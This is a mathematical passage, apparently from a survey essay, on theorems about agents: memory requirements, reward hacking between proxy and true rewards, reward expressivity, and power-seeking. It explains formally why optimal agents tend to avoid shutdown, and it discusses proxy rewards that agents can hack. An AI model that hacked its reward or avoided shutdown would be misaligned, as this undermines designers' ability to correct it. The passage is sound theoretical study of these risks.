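The alternating cart meets the theorem's condition while ignoring both its goal and its observations. It doesn't search, and nothing in it represents the line. Its loop amounts to a two-step clock. The post says that the loops are far from what we would need to call a policy an agent, and suggests that further assumptions about the environment might lead to world models or search.

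The theorem also allows for structure outside the automaton. An encoding function first turns the history and the goal into a string, which the automaton then reads. The only requirement is that different inputs get different strings, so the encoding could compute the best action and write it as the first letter. An automaton that stores that letter would perform perfectly, but the encoding would do all of the planning.

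Because robustness ignores constant factors, the condition can also miss policies that clearly are not tables. Suppose odd-numbered goals require a first move to the left and even-numbered ones a first move to the right. A perfect policy scores $n$, and always moving left scores about $n/2$. Both scores grow at the same rate, so the theorem does not apply to the perfect policy, even though no finite table could match it.

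### Ruling out a table by its length

One can also rule out a table without an endless series of environments, if one knows how long the agent's program is. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* notes that a program that computes a function has a fixed length, while a table gets longer with every case it covers. If $N$ test cases all have different inputs and outputs, even a perfectly compressed table takes at least

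$$2N \log_2(2N)$$

bits. For a program of 10,000 bits, 502 correct answers are enough to exclude a table.

Policies usually have few actions, so their tables take fewer bits. With two actions that are each right half the time, the same formula for compressed tables gives $N(\log_2 2N + 2)$ bits, and about 800 correct answers are needed to exclude a table. The bound assumes that the table stores every input. A bare list of answers in a fixed order needs only one bit per case, so the bound may not exclude it. The post calls its result a "very weak" selection theorem, where a selection theorem is one used to infer structure from performance.

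### Betting on the next observations

Nayebi asks what an agent's memory must contain when states are hidden. The memory can be any function of the agent's history, and it is tested with bets on what the agent will observe.

A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. The agent bets on whether the observations will fall in the set, and then the actions are carried out. The bet has no effect on the environment, so the agent's success depends only on its prediction. Its regret on a bet is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

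Suppose a bell at the right end rings when the cart delivers a load, but loads sometimes fall off and the bell sometimes rings by mistake. The cart is in the middle, and the test is to move right and listen for the bell. The bell will ring with probability 0.9 if the cart last visited the left end and 0.1 if it last visited the right end. The two histories are equally common.

A cart with the same memory after both histories must bet on "ring" with the same probability $q$ each time:

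| Last end visited | Chance of winning with merged memory | Best chance |
|---|---|---|
| Left | $0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$ | 0.9 |
| Right | $0.1q + 0.9(1-q)$ | 0.9 |

The two chances in the middle column average ½ for any $q$, so the cart's average regret is $1 - 0.5/0.9$, or about 0.44, which one bit of memory would reduce to zero.

In general, suppose that after one history a test succeeds with probability at least $½ + \gamma$, and after another with probability at most $½ - \gamma$. We draw pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and tests to go with them. If $\mu$ is how often we draw a pair that the memory merges together with a test that separates it in this way, Nayebi proves that the average regret satisfies

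$$\bar\delta \;\ge\; \mu\,\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

For the bell, $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\mu = 1$, which gives 0.44 again. If only one test in 20 concerned the bell, the minimum would fall to 0.022. An agent with an average regret of 0.03 might then have forgotten which end it last visited.

As in the sticky door example, low regret limits how often the agent can be wrong. If its average regret is 0.04, and half of its tests have a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, it bets wrongly on at most 9% of those tests.

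### Recovering the probabilities

If the bell rings with probability 0.6 after one history and 0.9 after another, the best bet is "ring" both times, so an agent can merge the two histories without doing worse on these bets. Nayebi gives an example in which no set of such bets would reveal the exact probability. The environment shows either 0s forever, with probability $r$, or 1s forever. For any $r$ between ½ and 1, the best answer is "yes" exactly when the set of observations includes the all-0 sequence, so an optimal agent answers every bet the same way whether $r$ is 0.6 or 0.99.

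We can recover the test's probability by having the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, $\lambda$. We repeat the choice for $K$ evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ and estimate the probability as the share of choices in which the agent prefers the test.

With $K = 10$, the lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the bell rings with probability 0.9, an optimal cart prefers the bell to the first nine lotteries, so the estimate is 0.9. For an agent with average regret $\bar\delta$, the average squared error is at most

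$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

A cart that stops one lottery too early gives an estimate of 0.8. It loses 0.05 on one choice in ten, an average of 0.005. Small errors near the true probability therefore add little regret, and the error in the estimate can be fairly large even when regret is low. With an average regret of 0.01, the typical error can be as high as 0.15 for $K = 10$, and adding more lotteries hardly reduces it.

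We can also tell from these choices whether the agent has merged the histories with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. An agent that merges them must give the same estimate after both, so its average squared error is at least $0.15^2$. The formula above then implies that its average regret is at least about 0.011 when $K$ is large.

The list of success probabilities for all tests is called the predictive state, and the belief state is one way to store it. To recover how the predictions change with each new observation, Nayebi assumes that the new predictions are a linear function of the old ones. The theorem for this recovery requires much lower regret. Even in a favourable case with four basic tests, two actions and three observations, the average regret must be below about 0.001.

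### Hidden domains and ordinary rewards

Agents usually act for rewards rather than place bets. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for an agent that isn't told which of several "domains" it is in. The domains look alike but can respond differently to its actions. If two domains call for different actions at a state that every near-optimal policy passes through, the agent's memory must differ between them when it reaches that state.

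Suppose two warehouses have the lift on opposite sides of the same junction. A good robot always reaches the junction at step 10, a wrong turn loses at least 1 in value from then on, and $\gamma = 0.9$ is now the discount factor. If the robot's value is within 0.05 of the best in both warehouses, its memory distributions at the junction must differ by at least 0.71, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If it reached the junction at step 30, the bound would be zero, because discounting would reduce a loss of 1 to about 0.04 and the robot could turn the wrong way every time while staying within 0.05 of the best.

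Good performance requires a memory that distinguishes the domains, but not necessarily one that describes them. Yamin and colleagues show that one can decode approximate transition probabilities from the memory if it also predicts the values of enough suitable goals. Good performance on the original goals doesn't guarantee this additional assumption.

### What the agent may forget

None of these results requires an agent to remember distinctions that its tasks never test. If the floor may be red or blue, and no bet or reward depends on the colour, a perfect agent can forget it. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that work through long tasks. As in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two histories can share a memory state if they call for the same later responses, even if the agent explored differently in each.

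Nayebi concludes that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must have matching memories, up to a relabelling of their states, if both store only the distinctions that affect confident bets. Real agents may store much more, and their memories could then differ.

Another corollary concerns tests that fall into separate blocks, such as questions about loads and questions about doors. Its conclusion, which Nayebi calls "informational modularity", requires only that the memory keep the distinctions that each block tests. The machine need not store them in separate parts, because a single number can encode both the load and the door.

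### When the memory is too small

The theorems quantify the loss from merging histories, but they don't identify which ones an agent with limited memory should merge. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) fixes the number of memory states and seeks the grouping of histories that least harms later decisions, though finding the best grouping is computationally hard.

What good performance implies about a limited memory isn't obvious. For example, an agent sees four random bits and must later report the value of one of them. The bit is chosen at random, and the agent is told which one it is.

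| Memory states | Chance of being right if it stores the first bits | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.6875 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

With two states, the agent does best by storing whichever value is more common among the first three bits. The stored value matches each of those bits three-quarters of the time. With four states, it should store the fourth bit as well. In both cases it may not know any of the first three bits for certain, but it answers more questions correctly than an agent that stored some bits exactly and forgot the others.

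### What each approach needs

The loop theorem and Nayebi's theorems start from different assumptions about memory:

| | Loop theorem | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A finite automaton of any size | Any function of the history |
| Evidence | Growth of performance over an endless series of environments | Average regret on a chosen set of bets |
| Conclusion | At least two actions lie beyond loops | The memory rarely merges histories that call for opposite, confident bets |
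| A machine that passes without planning | The cart that alternates left and right | A table with an entry for every tested history |

Nayebi's result about merging holds trivially for a general policy that uses its complete history as its memory, and for a table that lists complete histories, because neither merges any histories. The result becomes informative once we know that the memory is smaller than the history, as it is for any finite-state controller that runs long enough. The loop theorem does exclude tables, but no experiment can run the endless series of environments it requires, whereas a sample of bets is enough to estimate average regret.

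Neither approach meets Wentworth's standard. He rules out frameworks without hidden states, such as the MDPs of the loop theorem. Nayebi's theorems allow hidden states, but they concern what information the memory holds, not how it is divided into parts. A limit on computing time might help to establish that division. The planner that mixes modelling with planning generally needs more computation than one that separates them, and the reader who described it suggested trying to prove that the most efficient version must keep them separate.

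## Results about reward functions that change with the policy class

Two reward functions can give the same ranking of policies in a small class but different rankings once the class grows. In the earlier cart example, a reward for every delivery and a reward for only the first delivery began to give different rankings once the cart had one bit of memory. This matters when a designer trains an agent on a proxy, a reward that stands in for the one the designer cares about.

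### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable on a policy class if switching between some two policies in the class raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The two rewards may be equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the class identically, including ties, or one may be trivial, meaning it gives every policy in the class the same value. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

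Suppose the cart's designer wants deliveries, but the proxy pays 1 each time the cart arrives at the right end from the middle, loaded or not. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are:

| Policy | Arrivals (proxy) | Deliveries (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Always left in the middle | 0 | 0 |
| Drive to the right end and stay there | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Go back and forth between the middle and the right end | 4.74 | 0.90 |
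| Right in the middle 62% of the time | 2.94 | 1.46 |
| Round trips | 2.62 | 2.62 |

Every memoryless policy without coin flips has the same values as one of the first three rows. The two reward functions are unhackable on that class. They are not equivalent, because the second and third policies tie on deliveries but not on arrivals. The pair becomes hackable when policies can use coin flips or one bit of memory. A cart that switches from round trips to going back and forth gains 2.12 in arrivals and loses 1.72 in deliveries. Adding policies to a class can make an unhackable pair hackable, but it cannot make a hackable pair unhackable.

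### Policies as points

The general result depends on a policy's discounted visit counts $d^\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Its value is linear in these counts, with the rewards as weights:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, d^\pi(s,a).$$

Two reward functions give each policy a pair of values, which we can plot as a point in a plane. Suppose a class contains three policies, at (0,0), (1,1) and (2,3). Both rewards rank these policies in the same order, so the rewards are unhackable on this class. Adding a fourth policy at (1.5, 0.5) makes the rewards hackable, because that policy scores higher than the one at (1,1) on the first reward and lower on the second.

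The two rewards stop agreeing if the agent can randomize between policies, even without the fourth policy. Suppose the agent randomly picks a policy at the start, choosing the third with probability 0.45 and the first otherwise. Its expected values are (0.9, 1.35), which is worse than (1,1) on the first reward and better on the second. The expected values of all mixtures of the three policies fill the triangle between their three points, and every point inside it has nearby points that are better on one reward and worse on the other.

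A pair of reward functions can be unhackable only if all the policies lie on one line when plotted by their values under the two rewards. If the line slopes upwards, the rewards are equivalent. If it is horizontal or vertical, one of the rewards is trivial. If it slopes downwards, the pair is hackable.

This argument covers general policies, which can flip a coin at the start and remember the result, but stationary policies can't do that. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway, where choosing a direction once and keeping to it is very different from choosing again at every step. But for every general policy in an MDP, there is a stationary policy with coin flips that has the same visit counts, which is also why stationary policies were sufficient under a fuel limit. Stationary policies with coin flips therefore fill the same triangle, and the same conclusion holds for them.

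Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, which also covers smaller classes. Suppose a class contains an open set of stationary policies, meaning a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Then any unhackable pair on the class is equivalent or has a trivial member. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The visit counts of an open set of policies also form an open set, so we can move a short distance from a point inside it in any direction that the environment allows.
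2. For each reward, consider all the visit counts with the same value as this point. They form a flat surface, because value is linear.
3. If the two surfaces differ, a small step in some direction raises one value and lowers the other, so the pair is hackable.
4. If the surfaces coincide, linearity implies that the two rewards produce exactly the same ties throughout the class. An unhackable pair with the same ties ranks all policies alike.

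The same result holds for the policies within any fixed distance of the best value, and for the policies that choose one action at least 99% of the time in every state, because both sets contain an open set.

### Why finite classes are different

The conclusion reverses for deterministic stationary policies, because a finite environment has only finitely many of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and almost any finite policy class, there is another non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it.

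For the three points, subtracting $t$ times the second coordinate from the first gives the policies values of $0$, $1-t$ and $2-3t$. As $t$ rises from 0, the ranking first changes at $t = ½$, where the second and third policies tie. No two policies have switched order yet, so the reward at $t = ½$ is unhackable with respect to the first coordinate. The general proof finds such a reward by gradually changing a reward into its negative, which reverses every strict ranking, and stopping at the first tie.

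The path must avoid rewards under which all policies tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this is possible only if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original theorem. With only two policies, for example, another reward must preserve their order, reverse it or make them tie, and a reward that makes them tie is trivial.

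Skalse and colleagues also describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This pair of reward functions is unhackable on the eight deterministic policies. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward.

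Even the first proxy fails if the robot can randomize its choices. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy score rises to 1 but its true reward falls to 1.

### Errors in the world model

An agent can also have the right reward and the wrong model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable on a policy class if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward. As in the earlier result, if the class contains an open set, two models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one is trivial.

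On finite classes, the two kinds of error differ. An imperfect but unhackable reward almost always exists, while nothing guarantees an imperfect but unexploitable model. There are two geometric reasons:

- Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in a good state, stays there with probability $q$ and otherwise never earns anything again. At $\gamma = 0.9$ its value is $1/(1-0.9q)$, which is 1 for $q=0$ and 10 for $q=1$, but only 1.82 for $q = ½$.
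- A transition model has no negative, because probabilities can't be below zero. The argument for rewards used the negative to make sure that some ranking would eventually change.

The paper's counterexample has two states, each equally likely to be the start. Action 0 gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and action 1 gives a reward of 1 in the second. The policy class contains three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one takes action 0 in both states. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first policy has value 10, the second has value 0, and the third has a value between them, whatever the transition probabilities are. All models are therefore equivalent on this class, so no unexploitable pair of non-equivalent models exists.

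This counterexample disproves the guarantee but is harmless, because no error in the model can change the ranking. In a more worrying example from the paper, a robot receives a reward of 1 per step in a good state. One action keeps it there, while the other carries a 1% risk per step of ending all future reward. The model swaps the two actions, so a robot that plans with it always takes the risky one. Even with only two policies to choose from, the robot loses 0.83 out of a possible 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and about half of a possible 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

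The paper's positive result ignores small disagreements and holds for every policy class. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models' probabilities for the next state differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences). Then no two policies can be more than $\varepsilon$ apart in opposite directions under the two models if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

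For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ the right-hand side is 11, which allows discount factors up to about 0.909.

### Which policies can a reward single out?

A designer may also start with the desired behaviour and look for a reward that produces it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a task as a set of acceptable deterministic stationary policies. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, expresses the task if all acceptable policies are optimal and all others are worse.

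We can usually design a reward function that makes a given policy the only optimal one. The function assigns 0 to the policy's action in each state and −1 to any other action. This fails only if another policy differs from it solely in states that the agent never reaches. The two policies then have the same visit counts, so they get the same value under any reward function.

The more interesting counterexample has two rooms (states) that the agent visits in turn, each with buttons 1 and 2 (actions). A policy is acceptable if it presses different buttons in the two rooms. If both acceptable policies, "1 then 2" and "2 then 1", are optimal, then both buttons satisfy the Bellman equation in both rooms. Any combination of these choices is then optimal, including "1 then 1" and "2 then 2", so no Markov reward makes only the acceptable policies optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward can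 express "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

If every policy visits every state, a Markov reward can single out a set of policies exactly when the set is defined by which actions are allowed in each state, regardless of the actions chosen in other states. In the two-room example, there are four policies and 15 non-empty sets of policies, nine of which have this form. With four states and three actions, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ sets, of which only 2,401 have this form.

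Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which the acceptable policies must beat all the others but needn't tie with each other. In the two rooms, this makes the four sets of three policies possible too, for a total of 13. "Different buttons" remains impossible. A policy that isn't optimal can always be improved by changing its action in just one state, but any such change to either acceptable policy makes it unacceptable.

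Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the 2021 theorem as if every finite environment had a task that no Markov reward can express. The original theorem establishes only that some environments have such a task. The stronger version fails in an environment with a single state, where each policy is one action and a reward can single out any set of actions.

### Finding the reward

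Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists:

1. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the visit counts of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value and to beat every fringe policy by some margin.
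4. Use linear programming to find the largest margin. If it is positive, return the reward; otherwise no suitable reward exists.

The algorithm can ignore all other policies because a series of single-state improvements can turn any policy into an optimal one. A series that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through the fringe to enter it, so every unacceptable policy is at most as good as some fringe policy. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but a set of two acceptable policies has a fringe of at most 40.

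The algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the environment and the list of acceptable policies. It requires that rewards can take any numerical value, and the problem is NP-hard if only finitely many reward values are allowed. In experiments on small random environments, Abel and colleagues found that fewer tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

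### Giving the reward more memory

In the two rooms, the obstacle is that the reward has no memory. If it also depended on the previous button, it could be 1 for each change of button, and the two acceptable policies would receive the most reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines, which use a finite-state machine to track the history, can produce a ranking of four such policies that no Markov reward can.

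Abel and colleagues excluded history-dependent rewards partly because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length that such rewards may be impractical to learn. Adding the history to the state would make the reward Markov again but would also change the policy class. For example, including the previous button in the state of the two-room problem increases the number of states from two to four and the number of deterministic policies from four to 16.

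Using several Markov rewards at once also avoids the limit. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several such rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the two rooms, one reward could count presses of button 1 and another presses of button 2. Among deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones score well on both rewards. If random policies are allowed, an agent that presses buttons at random also scores well on both.

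Allowing coin flips can also make a task impossible to express with a Markov reward. Suppose a robot can clean either the attic or the kitchen each day, and the designer scores it by whichever room it cleans less on average. Without coin flips or memory, it cleans the same room every day, so both policies score 0 and a constant reward ranks them correctly. With coin flips, the best policy is to choose each room half the time. No Markov reward can make this the only optimal policy, because expected reward is linear in the probability of choosing the attic, so it is either constant or highest at 0 or 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all stationary policies that combines several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards produces the same ranking.

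### Preferences over histories

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis states that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) look for the exact conditions under which this is true. They begin with preferences over histories, without fixing an environment or a set of stationary policies.

Their first four conditions are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for preferences between lotteries, here lotteries over finite histories:

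- Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms hold exactly when some utility $u$ exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries correctly. This utility defines a reward that depends on the whole history. When the history $h$ grows by one step $x$ (an observation and an action), the reward is $u(hx) - u(h)$, and these rewards add up to the utility of the full history. But Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward. For instance, if utility depended on whether the number of 1s so far was a perfect square, no finite-state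 controller could keep track of this forever.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that putting the same first step $x$ in front of two lotteries $A$ and $B$ only rescales the difference between them:

$$u(xA) - u(xB) = \gamma(x)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(x) \le 1.$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when there is a Markov reward $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which may depend on the step $x$, such that $u(xh) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h)$.

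The two-room task violates the fifth axiom, which allows an earlier step to shrink a later preference but not to reverse it. In the right room, the agent should prefer 2 if it pressed 1 in the left room, and 1 if it pressed 2. The task with the unreachable state fails because Bowling and colleagues assume that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce, so two policies that produce the same histories must tie.

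Both approaches identify the same obstacle in the two rooms, but their conclusions cover different classes. The axioms concern all lotteries over histories, so even when they fail, a Markov reward can still work on a small policy class. For example, if the agent always presses 1 in the left room, the designer only needs to reward pressing 2 in the right room. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the standard axioms only to lotteries in which chance picks a deterministic plan. Its axioms don't determine how to value an agent's own coin flips without a further assumption.

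### Does a smaller class describe real learners?

Skalse and colleagues compare every pair of policies because learning algorithms are unpredictable and often fail to find the best policy. Skalse and Abate give a similar reason for requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly. They say that finding the best policy in robotics is usually infeasible, so the ranking of the others matters.

By this standard, deterministic policies are a poor model of many learners. Gradient ascent adjusts action probabilities continuously, so the policies it can reach typically contain an open set. A learner that follows a deterministic rule but acts at random exactly 1% of the time has a finite class, as does any program on a digital computer. But a finite class doesn't by itself make a particular proxy safe. If the cleaning robot can set its probabilities only in steps of 10%, its class is finite, but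 the proxy that omits the kitchen is still hackable.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the comparison much further, to a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. Its proof that the proxy is unhackable covers only these two policies and relies on a theorem that the optimal policy for the proxy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. This is useful if training reaches the proxy's optimum, but it doesn't cover the policies that the learner passes through on the way, including any it ends up with by stopping early.

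Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if it conflicts with the true reward only over behaviour that the learner would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters if the dishwashing reward ranks that policy too low. They suggest weighting conflicts by how likely the learner is to encounter them. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking in practice.

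They conclude that designers must prevent hacking by limiting the available policies, limiting optimisation, or not relying on reward maximisation at all. Limiting the policies is a safeguard only if something keeps the agent within the smaller class. For example, the proxy for the cart that earns rewards for arrivals is unhackable while the cart has no memory and does not choose actions at random, but it would become hackable if the cart could leave a mark on the track and read it later. Limiting the policies also assumes away part of the problem, since a designer needs to know a good deal about the true reward to identify a class on which the proxy agrees with it.

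## Applying results about unbounded agents to bounded ones

Shrinking the policy class can make a hackable pair of rewards unhackable. Many other facts about agents also depend on the policy class, so a theorem about unbounded agents may fail for an agent with little memory or time. Whether it fails depends largely on the theorem's logical form.

### Which inferences are valid

Suppose a theorem covers a large policy class, and the agent can follow only the policies in a smaller class inside it.

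| What holds in the larger class | Does it hold in the smaller class? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy has the property | Yes | No general policy for the cart earns more than 2.62, so no stationary one does |
| Some policy has the property | Perhaps not | A general policy can make round trips reliably, but no stationary policy can |
| The best value is $v$ | Only as an upper bound | The best stationary policy for the cart earns 1.46 |
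| Every optimal policy has the property | Perhaps not | The best general policy always takes a load right, while the best stationary one turns back 38% of the time |
| Every policy with low regret has the property | Yes, but perhaps no policy has low regret | On the line of three cells, no deterministic stationary policy visits both ends |

In the other direction, if some policy in a small class has a property, then some policy in any larger class containing it does too, but a property of every policy in the small class may not hold for every policy in the larger one. A property of optimal policies may not carry over in either direction, because the best policy in one class is usually not the best in the other. The exception is when the smaller class contains an optimal policy of the larger one. The two classes then have the same best value, so every policy that is optimal in the smaller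 class is also optimal in the larger.

The last row assumes that we still measure regret against the larger class, as the world-model theorem does.

A bound on lost value can show that some policy in the smaller class has low regret. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, truncation gives a finite-state controller whose value is within 0.1 of the best general policy's. A theorem about every policy within 0.1 of the best therefore applies to the best controller of that size. This kind of argument needs both a bound on the loss and a theorem that holds for policies with that much loss.

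### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several writers on AI risk have suggested that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid shutdown and gather resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned it into theorems about finite MDPs. They define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

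$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't affect it. The factor in front keeps power finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has power ½. If the agent can choose among $n$ such states, its power is about $n/(n+1)$ for $\gamma$ close to 1, which is 2/3 for two states and 3/4 for three.

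*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates its main argument with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. For any reward function that gives the three outcomes different values, there are six ways to assign those values to the outcomes.

1. If death has the highest value, swap its value with the cherry's. Going right is now optimal.
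2. Swapping death's value with the apple's also makes going right optimal, and gives a different reward function.
3. Each rearrangement that favours death therefore comes with two that favour survival, and no two cases share a partner. Four of the six favour survival.

The general theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first set as favour the second. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, and the agent could instead settle in any of several others, most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

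"Most" refers to a count of rearrangements, not a forecast of which reward function a designer will choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one.

The more powerful state is also not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues give an environment where one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second route is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. This can happen when the extra option lies on a detour. Suppose an agent can reach a fork with two final destinations either by a shortcut or by a longer road that passes an inn where it could stay forever. The inn has more power than the fork because it offers three places to settle instead of two, but the shortcut is better unless the inn is the best of the three.

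### How a limit on the agent can reverse the tendency

The theorems use deterministic stationary policies. In a finite MDP, at least one of these is optimal among all policies, so extra memory would not help an agent do better. The agents in the theorems are unbounded because they see the whole state and always find an optimal policy.

A driver who wants to keep his options open shows what happens without full observation. At a junction, he can turn left towards three clearly marked villages, or right onto a motorway with nine exits, each to a different town, and a tenth town at its end. He cares only about where he ends up, and each of the 13 places is equally likely to be his favourite.

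If he can count exits, the best destination lies to the right with probability 10/13, or 77%. If the exits look identical and, like the absent-minded driver, he can't remember how many he has passed, then without a coin or a clock he can only take the first exit or none. That leaves two possible destinations to the right and three to the left, so the best one lies to the right only 40% of the time.

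Turner and colleagues give a case in which the agent sees everything but hasn't discovered all its options. From state A, half of the actions lead to one final state and the other half lead to another. From state B, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and the remaining $10^{10^{10}} - 2$ actions lead to a fifth. An optimal agent has more power in B (3/4) than in A (2/3). An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions in B, so its power there is only 1/2 and A is better for it.

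Power can also be defined relative to a function that returns the best policy the agent knows for each reward. By this definition, an agent can gain power by learning more as well as by moving to a better state.

A short planning horizon can have the same effect. The player in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five possible actions, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that all of them except "down" lead to death. Most reward functions over outcomes would then make "down" optimal. But an agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward would choose "down" in only a fifth of the rearrangements of those rewards among the actions, and would die in the rest.

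### Agents that need not be optimal

Even if Pac-Man doesn't pick the best outcome, the proof still holds as long as changing the reward changes his choice in the right way. Turner and Tadepalli build a more general theorem on this property, which they call retargetability.

Let $\theta$ be any parameter that guides an agent's choice, such as a reward function, and let $p(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that it chooses an outcome in the set $A$. The agent is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if every $\theta$ that favours $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that favour $B$, and all of these rearrangements are distinct, even for different starting points. The theorem is that, among the rearrangements of any $\theta$,

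$$\#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n\;\#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') < p(A \mid \theta')\}.$$

In the Pac-Man example $n = 2$. With values of 0, 5 and 10, four very different agents have these chances of survival:

| Value of death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Choice in proportion to $e^{\text{value}}$ | Random choice among outcomes worth at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
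| 0 | 1 | 0 | almost 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | ½ |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | ½ |

Each row covers two arrangements. The first three agents favour survival in four arrangements and death in two. The last agent favours survival in two arrangements and is indifferent in the other four. The tendency to survive doesn't require optimality or even a preference for high values.

This is a valid way to extend a result to bounded agents, because the condition applies directly to the procedure that makes the choice. Some procedures fail the condition, such as the learning program DQN, which never got out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. No rearrangement of the rewards for items could make it leave, so the theorem can't be used to predict whether it will. An algorithm that explores further can respond to rewards in other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning algorithms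 will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

The procedure must also be retargetable over the right things. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the short-sighted player is retargetable over actions, so it tends to avoid "down", while a player with foresight is retargetable over outcomes. The theorem applies to both players but has opposite implications for their survival. Turner and Tadepalli don't yet see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

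### From theorems to trained systems

Turner and colleagues warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks have hidden states, but they expected their main conclusions to generalise. They also suggested that designers might be unable to switch off a misbehaving agent, because agents that maximise average reward would generally prevent shutdown if they could. The later paper used the game *Montezuma's Revenge* to discuss learned policies, but its claims about advanced trained agents remained speculative.

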